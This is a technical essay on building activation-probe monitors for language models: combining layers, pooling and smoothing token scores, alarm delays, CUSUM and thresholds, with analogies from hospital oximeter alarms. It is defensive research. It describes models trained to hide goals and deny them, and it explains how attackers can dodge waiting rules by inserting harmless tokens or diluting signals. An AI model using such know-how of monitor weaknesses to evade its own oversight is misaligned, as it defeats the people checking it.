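Combining layers can also reduce misreadings, since random mistakes by separate probes partly cancel out. The benefit depends on how independent those mistakes are. In *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, the psychologists Sorkin and Dai (1993) studied a listener detecting a sound through several partly correlated channels, and treated the channels as a group of observers who pool what they hear. A model's layers can be treated the same way. Their *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*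 (1994) gives equations for how well such a group can do, given its size, each member's ability and the correlation between members.

The case of equally good readings is easy to derive. Scale each of $n$ layer scores so that its standard deviation is 1 among harmful cases and among harmless ones. The distance between the two group averages is then d-prime, written $d'$. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two layers' scores within a group. Averaging the $n$ scores leaves the distance between the groups at $d'$ but shrinks the variance from 1 to $(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

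$$d'_{\text{combined}} = d'\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

The table applies this to eight layers, each with a d-prime of 1.5. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and a threshold that flags 5% of harmless cases.

| Correlation between layers | Combined d-prime | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.24 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 1.53 | 46% |
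| One layer alone | 1.50 | 44% |

If the layers were independent, eight mediocre probes would make an almost perfect monitor. At a correlation of $r = 0.8$, together they catch only six more harmful cases per hundred than one probe does. Adding more layers hardly helps. Reading all 32 would give a combined $d'$ of 1.67, and the limit for any number of layers is 1.68, which is a single probe's $d'$ divided by $\sqrt{r}$.

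Neighbouring layers are highly correlated because each layer only adds a contribution, $c_\ell$, to the activation it receives:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + c_\ell$$

Researchers often measure how similar activations in neighbouring layers are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 0.95 between some neighbouring later layers, such as layers 23 to 28 of one model.

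However, a designer can't use these similarities as $r$. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also finds values close to 1, and attributes them to all of a model's activations tending to point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10 that is the same for every input, and each adds a part of length 1 at right angles to both the shared component and the other's part. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the parts that vary have a similarity of 0. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts each layer's average activation before comparing, and still finds that neighbouring layers are fairly similar, more so in larger models. To find $r$, a designer has to run the probes on labelled cases and correlate their scores, separately for the harmful and harmless groups.

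*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions $c_\ell$ of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, an activation contains some material that will be gone one layer later. A maximum rule could raise an alarm on that material, while averaging two neighbouring layers would halve it. The study compared directions in the activations, not answers, so it doesn't show that the removed material was wrong.

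Readings from layers further apart overlap less. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) examined features linked to harmful content at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 7 responded strongly to requests about drugs and phishing. Layer 11 responded most strongly to phishing, and more to disinformation than layer 7 did. Layer 15 responded to several categories, including malware. Four widely spaced layers may therefore add more information than eight adjacent ones.

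Adding a different kind of monitor may help even more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against attempts to trick its models into helping with weapons. The scores from its activation probe correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's worked substantially better than using either alone.

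### When one layer should count against another

The formula for equally good layers describes random mistakes, but a wrong-dip is not random. If four middle layers all detect a real error that the model then corrects, averaging their readings only strengthens the evidence that the error occurred. The middle layers are worse than the late ones at predicting which errors will last, so a good rule has to weight them differently.

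Suppose a middle layer has a d-prime of 0.5 for telling lasting errors from harmless cases, a late layer has 1.5, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The plain mean has a d-prime of only 1.05, so adding the middle layer makes the monitor worse than the late layer alone. The best possible weighting has

$$d'^{\,2} = \frac{d_1'^{\,2} + d_2'^{\,2} - 2r\,d_1' d_2'}{1-r^2}$$

which gives a d-prime of 1.90. To reach it, the monitor must subtract about 0.64 of the middle score from the late score. Both scores rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as the topic of the prompt, and subtracting one cancels much of that shared variation.

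A middle layer that predicts poorly by itself can still improve a monitor, provided the monitor can give it a negative weight. A probe trained on several layers at once can assign negative weights, unlike a maximum, mean or vote across layers.

### Probes that read several layers together

The usual way to build such a probe is to join the activations end to end and fit one linear probe to the result:

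$$s = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{\ell} w_\ell \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b\right)$$

A linear probe trained on the concatenated activations of several layers adds up one linear score per layer, with all the weights fitted together. If the labels are based on the model's final output and the training data include corrected errors, fitting can give the middle layers negative weights, so that the probe discounts a temporary error in those layers.

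Cunningham and colleagues built a probe like this using every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes using fewer layers consistently did worse. This result is more useful to a monitor's owner than most because it compares the probes at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, where nearly all refusals are false alarms. It does not show how many of those refusals began with a state the model would have corrected.

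Reading every layer takes so little computation that saving it is no reason to leave any out. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a small separate model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor for 29 open models that combines readings from several chosen layers and adds less than 0.5% to serving overhead.

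The stronger reason to limit the number of layers is that more inputs need more training data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested a small neural network on activations from eight pooled layers and up to 100 tokens, or more than three million numbers per response in the larger models. The best probe on a single layer and token outperformed this network on 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

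The paper's main detector, ACT-ViT, did much better with the same inputs. It treats the grid of layers and tokens like an image and uses an image-recognition network that can learn which regions matter. Compared with the best earlier method on each combination, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 points lower to 7.05 points higher, with an average gain of 2.8. Part of that gain came from training on all 15 combinations together. Versions trained on one combination at a time gained 1.7 points on average and scored lower than the best earlier method on four of the 15. ACT-ViT also used many tokens, while the probes it outperformed used one, so the results can't show how much the extra layers contributed.

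Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues isolated the effect of combining layers better in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. Their detector, CLAP, reads every layer at the last token of the response, treats the layers as a sequence, and learns how much attention to give each. The baseline probes read the same token at the last layer only. Averaged over three question-answering tasks, CLAP beat the better of two such probes by 0.1 to 1.6 AUROC points, depending on the model. On Alpaca-7B, AUROC rose from 85.8 to 86.6. An AUROC of 85.8 corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.5, for which the formula with eight layers and a correlation of 0.8 predicts a rise of about 2 points. One would expect small gains if the layers largely repeat each other.

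The benefit of combining layers also seems to vary by task. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) compared an ordinary probe at 80% of the model's depth with a version that joined all layers and then described each case by its angles to a few hundred reference examples. The all-layer version was 3.9 AUROC points better at predicting, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a mathematics answer would be right. On trivia and safety tasks, the difference ranged from 1.6 points worse to 1.4 points better. Some of these differences could come from the reference examples rather than from combining layers.

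*Telling FIBS* compared detectors of sabotage by AI agents. On most of the larger models, the average of separate layer probes came within 0.05 AUROC of two more elaborate detectors. On Kimi K3, the average reached only 0.89, while both of the others reached 0.98. The more elaborate detectors read many tokens as well as several layers, so here too the layers may not explain the gap. A designer can reasonably start with a linear probe on a few well-separated layers and move to a learned sequence model only if it lowers the false-alarm rate on their own data.

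### Should a late layer confirm the alarm?

Late-layer confirmation looks like the obvious remedy for wrong-dips, and it costs almost nothing because the model has to run those layers anyway.

A late-layer check may add little to reading the output. For an operator who wants to stop a wrong digit, reading the last layer is almost the same as checking the digit itself. The late reading comes slightly earlier, but an operator can often hold back a finished token or tool call until a text monitor has checked it. Mishra and colleagues found that late-layer scores track refusals of harmful requests. A late check would therefore remove many needless alarms on those requests, but checking whether the model refused would too.

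This objection no longer holds when the output doesn't contain what the operator needs to know. *Telling FIBS* used copies of a model trained to pursue different hidden goals and to deny having them. Two copies denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other not. Their denials looked the same, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. The probe read layers from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so the result supports reading activations but doesn't show that a late layer alone would be enough.

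The more serious objection to requiring confirmation from late layers is that these layers can hide what the monitor is meant to detect. When Deng trained models to reverse a preference, Qwen2.5 learned a patch in its late layers, while Llama-3 changed in its middle layers. A late-layer check on the Qwen model might find only the patch. Deng also switched off Qwen2.5-7B's last layers on the who-did-what questions, which flipped 29.3% of the answers with the deepest dips and 3.4% of those with the shallowest. An auditor looking for behaviour that depends on a late correction would miss those cases by requiring late confirmation.

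Requiring a late layer to confirm each alarm can discard true alarms, even for an operator who cares only about outputs. Errors are harder to detect in the late layers of some models, as they were in Bar-Shalom's tests on Llama and Mistral. Suppose a middle layer raises 100 alarms, 25 for lasting errors and 75 for corrected ones. If the late check confirms 80% of the lasting errors and 20% of the corrected ones, 35 alarms remain, 20 of them real. Precision rises from 25% to 57%, but five errors that the middle layer caught now reach the user.

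A better rule can use how the score changes across all the layers. Two cases may both score 0.45 at a late layer, but one fell from 0.90 and the other rose from 0.10. A late-layer threshold treats them alike, although the first error is probably being corrected and the second may still be forming. A designer could train a model on outcomes, using as inputs the peak score, the final score, the drop between them and the depth at which the score last crossed the threshold. The same rule could record a high peak followed by a fall for a later audit without interrupting anyone, which answers much of the objection about hidden states.

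The evidence for this reply is indirect. Deng used trajectories to predict failures after compression and did not test whether they can reduce false alarms. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, which does not separate corrected errors from other harmless cases.

Suresh and colleagues applied a threshold, using CLAP to withhold answers it classified as wrong. With Llama-7B, it withheld 36.0% of answers on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and about a quarter of those were right. On StrategyQA, which requires reasoning in steps, it withheld 45.0%, and nearly half were right. The false-positive rates were therefore about 16% and 36%. Some of the extra false alarms on StrategyQA could come from errors that the model corrected as it reasoned, but the task may also be harder for the detector. The published counts don't separate these explanations, and there are none for a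 single-layer probe used in the same way. To show that the shape of the trajectory helps, a test would have to compare a detector that uses it with a late-layer probe, on both corrected and lasting errors, at the same true-positive rate.

Even a perfect rule for combining readings across layers would still raise many alarms on errors that the model later corrects. When a reasoning model writes a wrong step, its last layers have usually settled on that step. A reading from a late layer will then support the alarm, and the trajectory will look like that of a lasting error, even if the model corrects the step two sentences later.

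## Combining readings over tokens and waiting before alarming

A monitor can account for a correction in later tokens only if it waits for them before alarming. Hospitals have long used this kind of delay with pulse oximeters, clips that measure how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The alarm can sound as soon as the reading drops below a limit, or only after the reading has stayed there for a set number of seconds. With a delay, many brief dips end before the alarm sounds.

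### What a short delay does to hospital alarms

Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, applied different settings to recordings from 962 patients. Lowering the oxygen saturation limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. The share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 70.7% to 26.7%.

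Of every 100 alarms at the first setting, about 71 were for brief dips and 29 for longer ones. The second setting would leave 38 alarms, about 10 for brief dips and 28 for longer ones, so nearly all the alarms it removed would be for brief dips. The longer dips aren't all the same at both settings, though. A patient who hovers at 89% sets off the first alarm but never the second, and one long dip below 90% can include several below 88%.

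*Alarm Burden in Infants With Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia Monitored With Pulse Oximetry* (Herrick, Passarella and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar calculation for 20 infants with chronic lung disease who were monitored at home. The median fell from 23.1 alarms per eight hours with a 90% limit and no delay to less than one with an 80% limit and a 15-second delay. The lower limit accounts for part of that drop, but longer delays reduced alarms at every limit tested. Doubling the period over which the device averages its readings, from 8 to 16 seconds, made no significant difference at the 90% limit with no delay, so averaging and waiting are not interchangeable, at least for this signal.

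How much a delay helps depends on the signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) estimated that ten more seconds of delay in Helsinki operating rooms could remove 55% of alarms for a slow heartbeat and 42% of those for low oxygen, but only 11% of those for low blood pressure. A delay helps only if new readings arrive while the monitor is waiting. Blood pressure alarms probably benefit less because a cuff takes readings only now and then, so a low reading stands until the next one.

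### Whether patients came to harm

All three studies used recorded data, which can show how many alarms a setting would remove but not what would have happened to patients whose nurses came later or not at all. None of the infants in Herrick's study needed emergency treatment while on the monitor, so the recordings contained no emergency that a looser setting could have missed. Jämsä and colleagues call their reductions hypothetical maximums and warn that a momentary alarm can matter, as when a patient with a heart condition misses a beat.

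Two studies of newborns changed the actual alarm settings and tracked the patients' oxygen levels. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) first watched how staff at the Mayo Clinic responded to low-priority oxygen alarms. Of 131 alarms that stopped by themselves, 128 had needed no intervention. Over five rounds of changes, the team widened the alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, doubled the delay from 10 to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. Alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. The infants spent half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after the changes.

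Two of the rounds used the same limits and sensor but different delays for low readings. The round with the longer delay had 6 alarms an hour, compared with 10 in the other. Some of the patients differed between the rounds, so this is only a rough estimate of the delay's effect. Time in the target range is also a coarse measure of safety, because one late response to a rare emergency would hardly change it.

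The other study, *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* (Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska, 2019), was a randomised trial that switched 21 newborns each day between a 30-second alarm delay and a 90-second delay with slightly wider limits. The looser setting cut the median number of alarms from 5.2 to 1.6 an hour. Time spent at dangerously low oxygen levels was 0.2% with the looser setting and 0.3% with the tighter one, not a significant difference. Spells of too much oxygen lasting three minutes or more were rare. Eleven of the 14 came under the looser setting, but there were too few to show whether the setting caused them.

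This trial is the closest hospital parallel to a model that corrects itself, because a machine continuously adjusted each infant's oxygen. An alarm was useful only if the automatic adjustment had failed, and the longer delay gave it time to work. The result supports waiting when a reliable mechanism corrects most problems. Language models often correct themselves less reliably. In Phan's tests without planted errors, they corrected only 5 to 11% of the wrong conclusions they reached, so waiting would have delayed most of those alarms without making them unnecessary.

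### Averaging a probe's scores

For a probe, the nearest equivalent of a hospital delay is to require several high scores in a row. Developers more often average the scores of neighbouring tokens, which is called smoothing. Let $z_t$ be the probe's raw score for token $t$, before the function $\sigma$ maps it to between 0 and 1. In training, Cunningham and colleagues replace each raw score with the mean of the latest 16:

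$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Combining scores over several tokens is meant to stop one token with a spuriously high score from flagging a whole conversation. Averaging raw scores may not prevent this, because they have no upper limit. If fifteen tokens score −1 and one scores +20, the mean is about +0.3, which is above zero, the raw score that corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because one token can raise a 16-token mean by at most 1/16.

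Cunningham and colleagues also weighted their probe's training toward the tokens with the highest smoothed scores, which heavily penalizes a confident mistake anywhere in a harmless conversation. This suits how they use the probe, since a single flag blocks the rest of the reply. They compared versions of the probe that each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against the version with neither smoothing nor this weighting, less often against versions with one of them, and least often against the version with both.

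When the monitor is running, they switch to an exponential moving average:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$$

This average requires storing only one number, whereas a sliding mean requires the last 16 scores. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly older scores lose weight. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average reaches $1-(1-\alpha)^n$ after $n$ tokens. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the value in one of Kramár's probes, it reaches 0.75 after two tokens, so it smooths very little. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, it takes seven tokens to pass 0.5.

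A monitor can combine averages that cover different lengths of text. One version of *PGuard* (2026), a monitor from Alibaba, keeps several exponential averages of the activations themselves, some weighted heavily toward recent tokens and others reaching further back. A learned component sets how much weight each average gets alongside the current token. In Alibaba's tests, versions that used earlier tokens detected unsafe replies better than a version that judged each token separately.

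### Taking the highest average

A monitor that sounds when a moving average first crosses the threshold is in effect using the highest average in the response. For a window of $w$ tokens, this gives the maximum of rolling means:

$$s = \max_t\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} z_{t-k}$$

Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and replace the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$s = \max_t\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j z_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

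The probe learns to compute the weights $a_j$ from the activations, so it can give more weight to informative tokens. This can also undo the smoothing, because if one token receives nearly all the weight in its window, the window's average is close to that token's score.

Another approach is to require high scores in several windows. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, wanted to reduce false alarms on harmless scientific conversations that contain alarming words. They start with the 16-token means, pick the $K$ highest, and average those:

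$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in \text{top }K} \bar z_t$$

They set $K$ to 8. Training pushes the combined score of the eight highest-scoring windows up for harmful conversations and down for harmless ones, so even these windows must score low in a harmless conversation. The overlap between windows weakens this requirement. Each token falls in up to 16 windows, so one extreme token score could raise the scores of all eight.

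The second part of the method is a penalty on uneven scores:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the smoothed scores, weighted by $p_t$. The penalty is large when a few windows score much higher than the rest, and the weights make high-scoring windows count most. He and colleagues apply the penalty only to harmless conversations, because a harmful one may contain a dangerous request in one place and a follow-up much later. Extending the penalty to harmful conversations cancelled its benefit or made the probe worse.

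With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the full method raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier streaming probes. Gains were smaller in other comparisons. Performance on chemical weapons data was measured with a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 16-token method scored 78.9, the top-eight rule raised this to 81.0, and the penalty raised it to 81.7. Results for that model varied by almost 3 points between training runs, so the gain could partly be chance. Qwen3-8B showed similar gains with less variation. On general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the method gained at most 1.1 points.

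The eight-window rule operates only during training. In use, the monitor applies an exponential average with $\alpha$ = 0.1, so a developer who wants several separate pieces of evidence before each alarm has to add that requirement. The method still raises false alarms on long expert discussions full of technical terms. Smoothing can't remove these alarms because the scores stay high for many tokens.

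### What pooling costs on very long inputs

Combining token scores into one score for a whole input, known as pooling, requires balancing two risks. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage, while taking the maximum gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested both methods on very long prompts. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The attack prompts contained a harmful request before, after or within similar code.

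| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Peak of exponential average, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum, standard version | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, version with 20 separate scores per token | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% |

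The mean fails because a long prompt dilutes a short attack. If a 500-token attack sits in a 900,000-token prompt and its tokens score 15 points higher than the rest, it raises the mean by only 0.008. The 20-score maximum is too sensitive, because a single misreading can flag a whole prompt. If each token had an independent chance of causing a false alarm, one misreading in about 520,000 tokens would flag 82% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. To flag only 1.23% of them, the misreading rate would have to be about one in 73 million.

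The ten-token windows largely avoid both problems. A short attack can fill a window however long the prompt is, and an isolated high score has less effect. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further testing for that reason.

The differences also depend on the thresholds and the training prompts, not just on pooling. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, and choosing them on long prompts would change both columns. When they trained the learned weighted average on long prompts, it flagged 1.17% of harmless prompts and missed 1.34% of attacks, better than the ten-token windows on both counts. That training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

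Smoothed maximums do worse when the evidence is spread throughout the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a wrong answer could cause serious harm. The plain mean and two learned weighted averages worked best, ahead of the maximum and the maximum of rolling means. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. A wrong step in a calculation occupies a few tokens in a long response, much like the attack hidden in code, so short windows are a better starting point for detecting errors.

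These comparisons show how well each rule filters out misleading tokens. That is useful, but self-corrected errors are a different cause of false alarms, and none of the comparisons tests whether smoothing removes those alarms. Kramár's probes read prompts, before the model has written anything it could correct.

### How long to wait

To remove alarms on corrected errors, a wait has to outlast most of them while still being shorter than most errors that need a response. Suppose, as an invented example, that a probe's score stays high for 3 tokens on average when the model is about to correct an error, and for 40 when it isn't. Call each unbroken run of high scores an episode. Suppose also that an episode is equally likely to end at each token, however long it has already lasted. Episode lengths then follow a geometric distribution, and the chance that an episode with mean length $m$ lasts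 at least $k$ tokens is

$$P(\text{length} \ge k) = \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{k-1}$$

If the monitor requires ten high tokens in a row, $(2/3)^9$, or 2.6%, of the short episodes and $(39/40)^9$, or 80%, of the long ones still raise an alarm. The rule removes 97% of the unnecessary alarms but also 20% of the necessary ones. With 100 short episodes for every 10 long ones, precision rises from 9% to 75%.

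The table gives the same calculation for other waits. It also includes episodes with a mean length of 11 tokens, in case the errors that matter are shorter.

| High tokens required in a row | Removed, mean length 3 | Removed, mean length 11 | Removed, mean length 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 58% | 20% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 84% | 38% |

Most of the benefit of waiting before alarming comes from the first few tokens. Extending the wait from ten tokens to twenty removes very few additional short episodes but nearly doubles the number of long ones missed.

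The figure of 11 tokens comes from *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), which studied model responses in which people had marked hallucinations, meaning statements the source material did not support. The marked passages had approximately geometric lengths with a mean of about 11 tokens. A ten-token rule would miss 58% of them even if the probe scored every token correctly. Existing systems often wait for far fewer tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety monitor that treats a response as unsafe after two consecutive unsafe predictions.

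Requiring an unbroken run of high scores also means that a single missed token can prevent an alarm. If the probe misses one harmful token in ten at random, a 20-token episode contains ten high scores in a row only 70% of the time. A 16-token average tolerates a few misses. If high tokens score 0.95 and ordinary ones 0.1, the average passes 0.5 once eight of the 16 are high, whether or not they are consecutive.

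A written correction may come several sentences later, well after a ten-token wait has ended. Waiting several sentences before every alarm would let many real errors through. Before choosing a wait, a developer should let the model run without interruption and record how long the score stays high each time and whether the error reached the output. If the score stays high for largely the same lengths of time whether or not the error reaches the output, no waiting time will separate the two cases.

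### CUSUM, a formal rule for waiting

A run of ten high tokens treats a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one, and a single low score resets the count. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids both problems. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for continuous inspection, such as checking goods as they come off a production line. It keeps a running total of the evidence:

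$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t\right), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

The step $x_t$ is positive when token $t$ looks more like an error than like normal text, and negative otherwise. Ideally, it is the logarithm of how many times more likely the reading is during an error than during normal operation. In practice, developers often use the probe's score minus a constant. The floor at zero keeps a long normal passage from driving the running total far below zero, which would delay a later alarm.

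For example, let each high token add 1 and each ordinary token subtract 1, with an alarm threshold of $h = 10$. An episode of three high tokens takes the total to 3, and three ordinary tokens bring it back to zero. Suppose a lasting error instead produces a repeating pattern of nine high tokens and one ordinary token. A rule that needs ten high tokens in a row never fires. The CUSUM total reaches 9, drops to 8, and triggers the alarm when it reaches 10 at the twelfth token.

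CUSUM can also catch a signal too weak to stand out in any short window. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to how unpredictable each token of a prompt is, to find text an attacker has added. In one example, the CUSUM total reached its threshold, but a detector that averaged over 15-token windows never did. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up evidence over the turns of a conversation in the same way, because each message in a gradual attack may look only slightly suspicious.

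The threshold $h$ controls the trade between false alarms and delay. If the steps are independent, the average number of normal tokens between false alarms, $A$, grows exponentially with $h$, while the delay in detecting a real error grows only in proportion to it. For large $A$, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve is about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{D}$$

where $D$ measures how much information each token provides for telling an error from normal text. Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 for hallucinations, using 33 measurements per token, such as the probability the model gave to the token. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would only double it.

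Real detectors fall far short of this. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, Itkin's best CUSUM detector took 11.5 tokens on average to catch a hallucination, and it caught only 24% of them. No detector in the comparison caught more than 40%. That false alarm rate is too high for most uses, since the responses averaged about 120 tokens and would produce roughly one false alarm each. Itkin did not measure activations, so a good probe might do better.

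Itkin also measured the benefits of accumulating evidence and scoring each token more accurately separately. A simple linear score with no accumulation had a delay of 30.8 tokens. A better score for each token cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. A developer with a weak probe will therefore probably gain more by improving the probe than by refining the waiting rule.

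The theory also assumes that scores are independent, but neighbouring tokens' scores are not, and in Itkin's data the dependence lasted for about 22 tokens. A run of misreadings can then push the total over the threshold far more often than the formula predicts. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related total that would have a guaranteed limit on false alarms if it never reset to zero. The guarantee no longer holds when the total resets and scores depend on earlier tokens, so the false-alarm rate has to be measured on real outputs.

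The classical theory is also designed for a change that lasts, such as a machine that breaks and stays broken. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring deployed models similarly, as detecting a shift away from a baseline. When a model corrects its own error, the shift reverses. CUSUM will not raise an alarm if the shift ends soon enough, but when it does raise one, it cannot predict whether the model is about to reverse the shift.

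### Persistence did not predict spoiled answers

Waiting rules are based on the assumption that persistent errors are more likely to do harm. Goel and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic problems with planted errors, after preregistering the prediction that persistence would predict harm better than the peak score. For each problem, they calculated the probe's highest score at any step and the share of steps at which the score exceeded the threshold. Neither measure separated the errors that made the final answer wrong from those that did not, in any of the models.

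This is a reason not to assume that a longer alarm is a more serious one. But persistence had little chance of working in this experiment. The planted errors ran through all the later steps, so the evidence of an error remained whether or not the model would recover. The probe also fired on nearly all of these short problems, so persistence was probably high in nearly every case. As in the earlier failure test, there were very few spoiled answers to detect.

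The same paper has some evidence that waiting helps with misreadings. In sample traces without a planted error, the probe's score sometimes crossed the threshold briefly near the start. When the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens so far, the score settled below the threshold in these traces and stayed above it in the traces with an error. These are only six examples, but they fit the expectation that averaging removes brief misreadings without showing which real errors the model will correct.

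A fairer test of persistence would measure the score at every token on the model's own errors. It would also need to include errors that the model explicitly replaces with a correct value, because the probe's score might return to normal after the correction. If the score stayed high, perhaps because the wrong step was still in the context, waiting would not remove the alarm.

### When waiting is unsafe

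Waiting is dangerous if the output can do harm before the alarm sounds. When a system streams its reply, the user sees each token as the model writes it, so a monitor that waits 20 tokens may let the user read a complete dangerous instruction. *PGuard* points out that a decision made after the reply is complete can't protect a user who has already read it.

The problem is worse for an agent that can use tools. A password or a command that deletes a folder may be only a few tokens long, so the ten-token rule might never fire on either, even if the probe scored every harmful token correctly. Raghav's probe takes a single reading before each reply or tool call, so it has nothing to average within either. Waiting for a second reading would let the agent send the first reply, which might contain the secret.

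An operator can often avoid this by holding back the output while the monitor waits. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks a reply one sentence at a time and shows users only the checked sentences, while the model writes the next one. Users see the text slightly later as a result. For an agent, the operator can similarly let the model keep reasoning but hold each tool call until the monitor has finished. This gives the model time to correct an error in its reasoning, and the operator can base the alarm on the call the model finally proposes.

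Attackers can also exploit the waiting period. If the monitor needs ten high tokens in a row, an attacker only has to get the model to insert a harmless word after every nine high tokens. CUSUM is harder to defeat this way because one low score cancels only part of the total, but enough harmless text between harmful passages will still return the total to zero. He et al. warn that attackers could also dilute the signal in their method with harmless material.

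Waiting only when the evidence is moderate can limit these risks. The Mayo Clinic team changed the low-priority alarms and kept a separate high-priority alarm for oxygen below 80%. A model's monitor can likewise stop an irreversible action at the first very high score, but wait for more tokens when the score is only slightly above the threshold or the action is easy to undo. The immediate alarm will still go off for some errors that the model would have corrected, so it should cover only actions where a late alarm would do much more harm than an unnecessary one.

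## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

Setting a threshold, like deciding whether to alarm at once, means weighing how bad a missed alarm would be against how bad an unnecessary one would be. A low threshold catches more harmful cases but raises more false alarms, and a high one does the opposite. Signal detection theory has a formula for the best threshold, based on how bad each error is and the base rate of harmful cases.

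### The rule and where it comes from

Suppose a monitor gives a case the score $x$. The case is either harmful, $H$, or harmless, $N$. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. An alarm costs $P(N \mid x)\,C_{FA}$ on average, because it is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Silence costs $P(H \mid x)\,C_M$. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(N \mid x)} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

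Bayes' rule splits the odds on the left into two factors:

$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(N \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid H)}{p(x \mid N)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(N)}$$

The factor $p(x \mid H)/p(x \mid N)$ is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common this score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. The other factor is the odds of harm before anyone looks at the score. Moving it to the other side gives the rule:

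$$\frac{p(x \mid H)}{p(x \mid N)} > \frac{P(N)}{P(H)} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M} = \beta$$

The monitor should raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that a case is harmless, multiplied by $C_{FA}/C_M$. Here $C_{FA}$ is how much worse a false alarm is than staying silent on a harmless case, and $C_M$ is how much worse it is to miss a harmful case than to catch it.

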